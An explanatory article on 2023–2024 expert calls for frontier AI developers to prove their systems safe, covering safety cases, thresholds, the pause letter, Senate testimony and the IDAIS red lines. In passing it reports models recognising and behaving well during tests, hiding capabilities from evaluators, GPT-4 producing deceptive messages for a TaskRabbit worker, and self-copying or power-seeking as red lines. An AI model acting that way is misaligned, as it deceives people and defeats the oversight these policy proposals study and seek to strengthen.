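# Scientific and expert calls to put the burden of proof on frontier AI developers, 2023–2024

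## What does it mean to put the burden of proof on an AI developer?

In 2023 and 2024, a group of prominent computer scientists and policy researchers argued that companies building the most capable AI systems should have to show that those systems are safe. Software companies can usually sell their products without doing this, and anyone who thinks a product is dangerous has to make the case against it. The group wanted to reverse this burden for a handful of AI systems because they thought a mistake with one could kill people on a very large scale or leave people unable to control the system at all. They made the demand in open letters, testimony to legislators, and joint statements by Chinese and Western researchers.

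Frontier AI means the few most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that make them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is important because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

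### The parts of a burden of proof

The term "burden of proof" comes from law. Black's Law Dictionary, as quoted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, defines it as a party's duty to prove a disputed assertion, and adds that it determines who loses when there is no evidence or when the answer is too hard to find. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution carries the burden, so the defendant goes free if the jury remains unsure. The second part of the definition matters more for AI.

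A burden of proof has four parts, and proposals about AI differ on all of them. One part is who must carry it, which can be either the developer or whoever wants to stop the developer, such as a regulator or an outside researcher.

The developer also needs a specific claim to establish, because "this model is safe" is too vague to test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers, as an illustration, the claim that the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million a year.

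Somebody must then judge the claim against a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. For a frontier model, the judge might be the company's own board, an independent auditor or a government agency. As late as February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no established mechanism existed for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

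Finally, the duty to provide proof means little unless there are consequences when the proof falls short. The developer may have to shelve the model, add safeguards, or offer it to fewer users.

Lawyers also distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion. A developer that only has to publish its test results has a burden of production. One that has to convince someone before it may go ahead has a burden of persuasion, which is much heavier. It is easy to mistake a law that imposes only a burden of production for one that imposes a burden of persuasion.

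### One model under two rules

Much of the evidence about a frontier model comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do a specified harmful thing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities to test for, including breaking into computer systems, helping to acquire weapons, and escaping onto outside computers. These tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If a model doesn't write working attack code, for example, the testers may just have asked in the wrong way. OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning in steps significantly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that a model might recognise a test and behave well during it. Bengio and colleagues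 reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that by 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The company's biologists question the model and find that some answers are expert, while others contain mistakes that would ruin the work. The company then runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The group with the model does slightly better, but the groups are small and the difference could be due to chance. After both tests, nobody can say whether the model is dangerous.

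In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called the ordinary rule "safe unless proven unsafe" and rejected it for coming frontier systems. When the evidence is inconclusive, the choice of rule alone decides whether the developer releases the model. Under the ordinary rule it can, because the people who object have not proven the model unsafe. If the burden is reversed, the developer has to wait because it has not proven the model safe, perhaps until it has run a larger study or built safeguards strong enough to make the answer matter less.

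Several companies faced a similar situation in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the companies released the models with additional safeguards. This outcome fits neither rule exactly. The doubt counted against the models, as it would under the reversed rule, but the companies themselves decided to release them.

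The choice of who carries the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is mixed, and how often it matters depends on the standard of proof. Suppose *p* is the probability, after all the tests, that the model is acceptably safe, and *s* is the probability a claim must reach to count as proved. If the objectors carry the burden, they must show danger with a probability of at least *s*, so the developer may release the model whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *s*. If the developer carries the burden, it may release the model only when *p* is at least *s*. Under a strict standard of *s* = 0.95, a model with a *p* of 0.6 may be released if the objectors carry the burden but not if the developer does. The same is true of any model with a *p* above 0.05 and below 0.95. If *s* is just above 0.5, roughly the civil standard, the burden affects the decision only when the evidence for and against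 safety is almost evenly balanced.

A demand to move the burden is therefore incomplete until someone also names the standard. The arithmetic is simpler than practice, because developers do not have a trustworthy *p* for a real frontier model, and the safety policies they had published by early 2026 typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

### What the developer would hand over

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies often meet this kind of burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the imaginary model above, the scope might be public access through a website that filters the model's answers. The objective would be to limit the risk of mass deaths, and the argument would be that the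 model is not capable enough to help a novice past the hard steps. The evidence would include the uplift study, which is too small to support the argument, so the case would fail. Typically the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless the arguments are convincing, so requiring a convincing safety case before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. They also report a long-standing criticism from other industries that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review.

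Some policy researchers use the term *affirmative safety* to mean much the same thing as reversing the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a move from finding failures afterwards to proving safety.

### When the proof falls due

A government or a company could ask for proof before training, during training or before release, and different evidence is available at each point. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to argue from weaker models, either earlier ones or small experimental ones, and forecast what a larger training run will produce. Shevlane and colleagues recommend this but note that some capabilities appear only at greater scale, which makes forecasting much harder. During training the developer can test the unfinished model at regular intervals and pause if the results look bad.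 Before release it can test the finished model, give outside researchers access and decide which guardrails the release needs.

The evidence improves as the work goes on, but stopping becomes more expensive. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval both before development and before deployment, puts the capital cost of training a frontier model at about a hundred million dollars and growing. A company that has spent that much has strong reasons to sell the model. A dangerous model can also do damage before release. Thieves might copy it, or it might plant weaknesses in code that staff use it to write. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that even use inside the company could require tests beforehand. Requiring proof before training catches these dangers, which a rule that applies only at release misses, but the developer has the least evidence at that stage.

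After a model is released, users find new ways to use it and developers keep updating it, so Shevlane and colleagues want developers to keep reassessing it while it is in use and to withdraw it if necessary.

### Thresholds and red lines

Few people want these requirements to apply to every small program, so most proposals set a danger threshold, a level of capability or computing power above which developers face stricter duties. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could start with models trained using more than some very large amount of computing power. This is practical because a developer can calculate the computing power of a training run before starting it, but can measure a capability only once there is something to test. However, computing power is a rough measure of danger. Better data and algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount, and newer models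 can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which a threshold based on training does not count.

A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system should be allowed to have or show, whatever duties its developer accepts. Chinese and Western scientists drew up a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. By contrast, a developer may build a model above a danger threshold if it accepts the duties that follow.

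IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a later meeting in Venice, adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability suggesting that a model may cross or come close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, and so would bear the burden of proving that the model does not cross a red line.

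### The position in early 2023

At the start of 2023, no such rule bound frontier developers in the United States or Britain. No general law required them to test their models or to hold back a model that did badly, but some companies ran tests voluntarily. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, a team at the outside research group Alignment Research Center, examined whether the models could spread by themselves, which would include earning money, renting computers and running more copies. Shevlane and colleagues recount that during the GPT-4 test, the testers used the model to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and its testers also checked the model's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to buy certain chemicals.

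In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government planned to regulate the context in which people use AI rather than particular technologies, and gave foundation models as an example of a technology whose risks vary with its use. The law firm Wiggin noted at the time that the government was proposing no new legislation, though it might later give regulators a statutory duty to consider its principles. In the United States, Congress had still enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under ordinary law, someone injured by an AI system could sue, but only after the harm, and would generally have had to prove the case.

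Seven of the people who set out to change this recur throughout the story:

- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the Mila research institute, holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.
- Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, has won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, and left Google in 2023 with public warnings about AI.
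- Andrew Yao, another Turing laureate, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.
- Ya-Qin Zhang, once president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and, with Bengio, Yao and Russell, convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023.
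- Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance, was at the University of Toronto in these years and later moved to Johns Hopkins University.
- David Krueger was at the University of Cambridge when he joined the other six as an author of the *Science* paper.

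## Who asked for proof of safety before October 2023?

In the spring and summer of 2023, two groups asked AI developers to prove that their systems were safe, for different reasons. Some researchers feared that a future system would kill a great many people or escape human control. Campaigners for corporate accountability wanted to limit companies' power and stop harms they were already causing, such as discrimination in housing and credit. People in both groups pointed to the rules for selling medicines, a comparison that lawyers had been making for several years.

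### The drug-approval model

American drug law shows how much depends on whether a company can sell a product before the regulator has made a decision. Under a 1938 statute, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, the company has had to wait for the agency's approval and also show that the drug works.

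Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, applied this model to software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. He thought lawsuits and prosecutions after the event would work poorly for algorithms, because even their makers may be unable to predict or explain their behaviour. A year earlier, another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, had proposed a less restrictive plan in which an agency would certify AI systems. Developers that failed to prove a system safe could still sell it, but they would lose some legal protection and have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could show they had been careless.

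Prior approval was also fairly popular with the public. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent of respondents wanted a regulator to approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA approves drugs. In an April 2023 survey, support was 70 percent.

### The argument from extreme risk

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The institute lists 31,810 signatures. Russell and Bengio both signed, and Bengio's institute, Mila, confirmed his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories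 in open letter*.

In one of its two versions of the demand for proof, the letter calls for developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This confidence has to be well justified, and it has to be greater for systems with larger potential effects. Developers would have to provide the proof before development. However, the letter does not identify the "we" who must be confident, and without a judge nobody can tell whether a developer has met the burden.

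The other, more practical version would have labs and independent experts spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A developer would then only have to show that it had followed the protocols. The people who wrote them, including the labs, would have the harder job of showing that following them makes systems safe.

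The legal precedent that the institute cites in a footnote does not support this criminal standard of proof. The footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those principles require that AI systems not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which limits how much risk a system may carry, whereas reasonable doubt concerns how sure people must be that the system is within the limit. For example, car makers may sell cars that sometimes crash, and a regulator can be more or less certain of how often they do.

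The signatories were worried about harms as varied as propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation. No leading lab paused. A year later, the Future of Life Institute complained that even companies that took safety seriously kept experimenting until their experiments became manifestly dangerous, and only then considered stopping.

The Statement on AI Risk, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, is better known than the letter but much less demanding. Its one sentence calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the call for a pause. The statement helped make extinction a respectable subject, but it gave nobody a duty and included no test, judge or deadline, so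 a chief executive could agree with all of it without having to change how the company released its models.

### What witnesses told the Senate

On 16 May, two weeks before that statement, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and persistent critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy told them to assume that part of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI to kill everyone, and asked which two or three reforms they would make. The exchange appears in *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*.

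Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, and for an agency that would monitor systems after release. The agency would be able to recall faulty systems, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. Altman proposed an agency that would license work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits of whether companies met them. Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* reported that several senators seemed to agree with him about the agency.

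Marcus's review would apply to any system a company wanted to release to a very large public, however modest its abilities, while Altman's licence would apply to the most capable models. The harms discussed also varied. Despite Kennedy's question, Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* found the widest agreement on disinformation, biased decisions, invasions of privacy and lost jobs.

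Written questions from senators exposed a difficulty with the drug comparison. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) wanted companies to pay for inspections but admitted that he did not immediately see a way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers. If a regulator had demanded such a guarantee, no company could have offered teenagers a chatbot. Drug regulators avoid this problem by weighing a medicine's risks against its benefits for particular patients. To review chatbots the same way, regulators would have to decide how much harm to teenagers is acceptable, and for what benefit.

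The same subcommittee heard Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 25 July. Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, began with the problem of how people can forever keep power over machines that will eventually be more powerful than they are. He wanted the government to make companies withdraw systems that broke certain rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He expected developers to object that preventing such violations was too hard, and told the senators that this was no excuse. He thought that researchers would eventually build provably safe AI and that governments could then require it.

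A recall happens only after a system has broken the rules, so Russell's immediate proposal still left much of the work of finding danger to people outside the company. His refusal to accept difficulty as an excuse matters more for the burden of proof. A developer that doesn't know how to make its system obey the rules is in much the same position as one that can't show its system obeys them, and Russell thought the developer should bear the consequences.

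Amodei called for requiring new models to pass demanding safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and by the government's national security experts. Bengio urged governments to limit who could use very powerful systems, impose duties and oversight on those who did, and fund research into keeping such systems under control. Neither specified how strong the evidence of safety would have to be.

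### A licence for frontier models

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, including Hadfield and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out a more detailed scheme. They suggested that a developer might need a government licence to release a frontier model widely. The developer would receive and keep the licence if it "demonstrated compliance" with a set of safety standards. They compared this to the rule that a company can sell a drug only after proper testing.

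They also considered requiring a licence to develop models, since thieves could steal a model before its release. To get one, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess risks before each new training run. The United States already regulates some dangerous research this way. Anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

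The authors reserved licensing for models that might cause large-scale harm, and only where other regulation looked inadequate. They did not want it for the systems of 2023 because they thought it might be too burdensome. They also worried that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that regulators who depended on the industry's expertise might end up serving the industry.

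The scheme sounds like a full reversal of the burden of proof, but it is less than that. The authors sketch what should happen after four possible results of a risk assessment:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, even after users have found ways to improve the model, the developer may release it without special restrictions.
- If the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer may release the model with careful monitoring and some limits on who can obtain a copy.
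- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer must add strong safeguards.
- If the risks are severe and the developer cannot reduce them with high enough confidence, it must not release the model and should consider deleting it.

The burden of proof matters when the result is uncertain, and in that case the authors let the developer go ahead. Their example is an assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person does but cannot produce new insights. If monitoring for perhaps twelve months revealed no clear evidence of a severe risk, the regulator could class the model as posing none. During that period, people outside the company would be exposed to a danger that nobody had ruled out.

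So the developer has to produce evidence from the start, but has to persuade others that the model is safe only if the assessment finds a severe risk. This compromise is reasonable if monitoring would reveal a problem in time and the company could still withdraw the model. It works badly if the first serious misuse is a catastrophe or if people have already copied the model.

### The argument from corporate accountability

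The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it. Several of its members had joined the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, as advisers in 2021. In April 2023 the institute's leaders published its annual report, *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023). The first of their four priorities was to make companies demonstrate that they were not doing harm, so that the public and regulators would not have to keep finding harms after they occurred. In the web edition, the institute wrote more strongly that companies should have to "affirmatively demonstrate" this.

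Kak and Myers West began by noting that journalists and independent researchers had found many of the known failures of AI systems by testing them from outside, with little money or access. They then compared technology companies with banks. The effects of a large bank's actions can spread through the economy in ways that nobody foresees, and after several financial crises, they argued, people broadly accepted that banks should have to show that they were limiting harm and obeying the rules. They argued that technology companies should have to do the same, because their effects are also wide and hard to predict.

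Companies would mostly have to show that they complied with the law, including laws against discrimination. The report also called for rules requiring companies to show, before any harm occurred, that their systems were fit for public or commercial release. For software that manages workers, Kak and Myers West wanted to move the "burden of proof" from workers to developers and employers. They also wanted merging companies to have to show that their deal was not anti-competitive. Their list of harms included unequal treatment in housing, credit, health care and education, surveillance at work, and the concentration of economic and political power, but not extinction.

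Kak and Myers West disagreed sharply with the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a strong system of auditing and certification. They thought audits should not be the main response to harmful AI. Auditors had no settled standards, and companies were already building and selling their own auditing tools. A European law on online platforms requires audits for "systemic risks" to basic rights, a term so broad that the auditing firm Deloitte proposed to apply its own methods. The most revealing audits had come from outsiders, but a policy that relies on them leaves the search for harm to the people with the least money to do it. The Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, quoted this criticism when the US government asked for comments on AI accountability.

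A company that must prove it does no harm has to offer evidence, and somebody has to check it. Kak and Myers West had two partial answers. They wanted to ban a few uses, such as software that claims to read workers' emotions, regardless of the company's evidence. For other uses, they preferred regulators to inspect systems against a specific legal standard, as the Australian competition authority did when it examined the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel-booking website. Neither answer gives a regulator a way to judge a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything.

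In August 2023, AI Now and two other American advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called for companies to prove that their AI systems are not harmful at each phase of the life cycle. Almost no product could literally be proven harmless, but the detailed requirements in Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) are narrower. A company would document how it looked for reasonably foreseeable harms and what it proposed to do about them. It would also show that it complied with the law and that the system worked as advertised. Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving the system, and a version of the documents would go into a public federal database. After release, the company would face yearly assessments of the system's effects on civil rights and privacy, with full access for independent auditors.

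The three groups described drug approval at length and noted that only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. Drug companies know they may never be able to sell a drug they are developing, and the groups wanted AI companies to work with the same expectation. They did not ask for an "FDA for AI", because they thought AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible. They also did not specify a standard of proof, so the framework does not establish what a regulator should do with conflicting evidence.

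The main demands compare as follows.

| Source | What the developer must show | To whom | When | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Positive effects and manageable risks; safety beyond a reasonable doubt | Outside experts, with no named decision-maker | Before development | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control |
| Marcus, May 2023 | That the system passes a safety review | A government agency | Before wide release, with monitoring afterwards | False beliefs, harm to young users, wider misuse |
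| Anderljung and colleagues | Compliance with safety standards | A licensing authority | Before release, perhaps before training | Severe threats to public safety |
| Kak and Myers West | Absence of harm, mainly through compliance with the law | Mostly regulators | Before release and during use | Discrimination, surveillance, corporate power |
| Accountable Tech | That it has dealt with foreseeable harms, obeys the law and works as advertised | Regulators, with public documents | At every phase | Discrimination, scams, loss of privacy, corporate power |

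### How far the two groups influenced each other

The two groups read each other's work, but cited it more to disagree than to borrow from it. The Future of Life Institute's letter first cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which AI Now also admired. The institute used it as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Within days Bender, Gebru and their colleagues publicly rejected the letter, which they thought distracted people from harm that was already happening. They rejected its reasons but agreed with much of its conclusion about who should be responsible, arguing in the same reply that the onus of making tools safe should be on the companies that build and deploy them.

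Kak and Myers West in turn cited the letter, in a footnote to a passage on hype. The passage argues that anxiety about large models, like excitement about them, makes the technology seem more important than its performance justifies. Their report came out less than three weeks after the letter and does not cite it when setting out the duty to demonstrate an absence of harm, so they probably did not take that idea from the letter.

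By August 2023, the three groups behind the Zero Trust framework were accusing industry leaders of playing up extinction to delay rules on present harms. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), the AI Now Institute's edition of the framework, accompanies this accusation with links to a *New York Times* article from the day of the Statement on AI Risk and to coverage of Altman's testimony. Yet the groups also justified their comparison of AI with medicines partly by noting that the companies themselves said AI posed a longer-term risk to human existence. Companies that say this about their own products are in a weak position to argue that others should have to prove the danger.

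Researchers concerned with extreme risk were less hostile in return. On the day of the July hearing, Aguirre (2023), on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress to act and named discrimination and disinformation alongside threats to human existence in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*. Anderljung and colleagues also called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems and credited a long tradition in AI ethics of publishing the features of a model that bear on its risks. When discussing licensing, however, they cited the May Senate hearing and compared AI with medicines, aviation, power generation and banking.

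The two groups could easily have reached similar demands for proof on their own, and none of this shows that either took the demand from the other. Both had a familiar model in drug regulation, which lawyers had recommended for algorithms years before ChatGPT.

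## What did Chinese and Western scientists jointly ask developers to prove?

From October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists jointly demanded proof from developers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series, and participants at each of its five meetings signed a joint statement. In the first three statements, they described in increasing detail what developers should prove, to whom and how. By the fifth, in April 2026, they were mostly asking for other things.

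| Place | Date | Hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control |
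| London | April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS.

### Ditchley Park: satisfying the regulator

The first meeting took place shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In the same month, the four conveners and others circulated the first version of what became the *Science* paper. Nineteen people signed the Ditchley statement, including Hadfield; Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. None of the nineteen listed a frontier developer as their employer.

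The signatories wanted developers to "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross red lines defined by governments. Developers would have to do this before deployment and, for the most advanced models, also during training. The signatories also wanted governments to immediately shut down any system that crossed a line, along with all its copies. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the English and Chinese texts.

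The Future of Life Institute's letter had left open who must be confident that a system is safe. The Ditchley signatories named the regulator, and their wording creates a burden of persuasion. However, they did not yet list any red lines, so a developer could not have known what to prove. They also left the standard of proof to each regulator, so the evidence required might range from a summary of test results to more than any developer could provide.

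Translated literally, the Chinese version requires developers to prove to regulators, during the training and before the deployment of the most advanced models, that their systems will not cross the red lines, in order to obtain the regulators' approval. The English uses "should" where the Chinese uses "must", and its readers have to infer that an unsatisfied regulator could stop the model. The Chinese is also narrower because it limits the whole duty to the most advanced models, whereas the English limits only the duty during training. The choice between "prove" and "demonstrate" makes little difference, since the Chinese word *zhengming* can mean either.

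This is weak evidence that the Chinese signatories wanted a stricter rule than the others. The sentence with "must" is still one of a set of recommendations, and the Chinese version is firmer elsewhere too. In English the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, and in Chinese they believe that it will. Translations in this series have also been loose. The 2026 London statement warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, published both versions in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

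The joint statement asked for proof only once training had begun, but two of the conveners who signed it went further in the press release. Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. Russell agreed, and said that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio presumably referred to the safety of an approach because there is no model to test before training.

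The signatories recommended several other duties that would give regulators information to assess. Developers would have to register models above a set capability level, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits of their security and their models' safety. They would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions could be especially useful because if a developer predicts that its model will fail a hacking test and the model passes, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other claims about it.

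### Beijing: five red lines

The second meeting, in March 2024, supplied the missing list. The signatories called it non-exhaustive and planned to add to it at later meetings:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people explicitly approve and help. The ban also covers building new systems that are about as capable or more so.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
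- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

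The bans on self-copying and cyberattacks concern a system's abilities, rather than its behaviour as the ban on seeking power does, and tests are poor at showing that a system lacks an ability. Several red lines also depend on words such as "unduly" and "substantially". For example, a search engine slightly increases a weapon designer's abilities, so somebody has to decide how much help is too much. The signatories recognised this problem and asked for ways to make the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

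A developer would have to rule out the banned kind of deception before anyone could rely on its other test results. If a model can hide its abilities from testers, its failure to copy itself in a test is weak evidence that it can't.

The Beijing signatories then stated the burden of proof more directly than the Ditchley group had. IDAIS put "the onus" on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the red lines, and named three kinds of proof. In the case of self-copying, they would work roughly as follows:

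- For a rigorous empirical evaluation, testers might give the model tools, money and instructions to copy itself, and see how far it gets.
- For a quantitative guarantee, the developer would establish an upper limit on the chance that the model copies itself over a certain period.
- For a mathematical proof, the developer would describe the system and its surroundings precisely and deduce that copying is impossible.

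These are very different standards. A test shows what happened in the cases somebody checked, while a valid proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. But the signatories offered the three as examples, joined by "or", so a developer could reasonably claim to have met the burden with good tests alone. The sentence also omits the regulator and the deadline that the Ditchley statement included.

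Other parts of the statement suggest that national regulators would judge the developers' proof. Developers would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and governments would gain the power to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models. To have access to global markets, countries would have to show in an international audit that their domestic rules met a common standard. The signatories did not explain who would carry out the audit or why powerful countries would accept it.

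Twenty-four people signed the statement in Beijing, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. They included Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Three others came from companies that might have to meet the burden of proof: Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Their signatures are better evidence of agreement than a professor's, because their companies would have to spend time and money complying with the rule. But the statement contained no promises by companies and did not require any of them to change how they released their models.

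### Venice: the Safety Assurance Framework

In September 2024, participants at the third meeting discussed how governments could enforce the red lines. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement, so the signatories now included staff of developers in both China and the United States. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, also signed.

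The signatories proposed a Safety Assurance Framework, under which developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that nothing they build or release will cross a red line, such as the five from Beijing. Before any particular model is judged, scientists would reach further agreement on the risks, and someone, perhaps a regulator, would then set early-warning thresholds. For cyberattacks, one threshold might be the ability to break into a small company's network with some human help, which is well short of the red line.

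States would require developers to test regularly for worrying capabilities. Before release, independent auditors would check developers' claims, with enough access to their staff, systems and records to do so.

The Venice signatories asked developers of models above a threshold for a high-confidence safety case. This was a higher standard than in Beijing six months earlier, where rigorous testing had been one of the acceptable kinds of proof. The signatories thought that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced one is safe, so passing more tests would not be enough. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case would also have to cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. A technical argument gives less assurance if managers under pressure to launch can ignore the people who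 wrote it.

States could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it. A developer might therefore have to pause training until the experts decided.

The developer's duties would continue after release because models interact with users and other AI systems in ways that are hard to predict. Monitoring could include automatic checks of the model's behaviour, a central database of incidents, and reports on where important services depend on AI. Software could also check whether the safety case's assumptions still held. For example, if the case assumes that the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the software could safely shut the model down if someone ran it elsewhere, without anyone first having to prove that it had become dangerous.

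The Venice recommendations are worded more strongly for some steps than for others. Developers "must" demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines and "should" submit safety cases. States "should" mandate tests and audits but only "could" require expert approval, so a government could leave out approval and still claim to follow the recommendations. Without an approval requirement, a company could submit its safety case and release the model while the authorities were still reviewing it, much as under American drug law before 1962.

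The safety case also has two published definitions. The official IDAIS text defines it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema*, reproduced the recommendations in full as the meeting ended, but with a different definition. In that version, the safety case must show, in a transparent and explainable way, that the design achieves "a low probability of harm".

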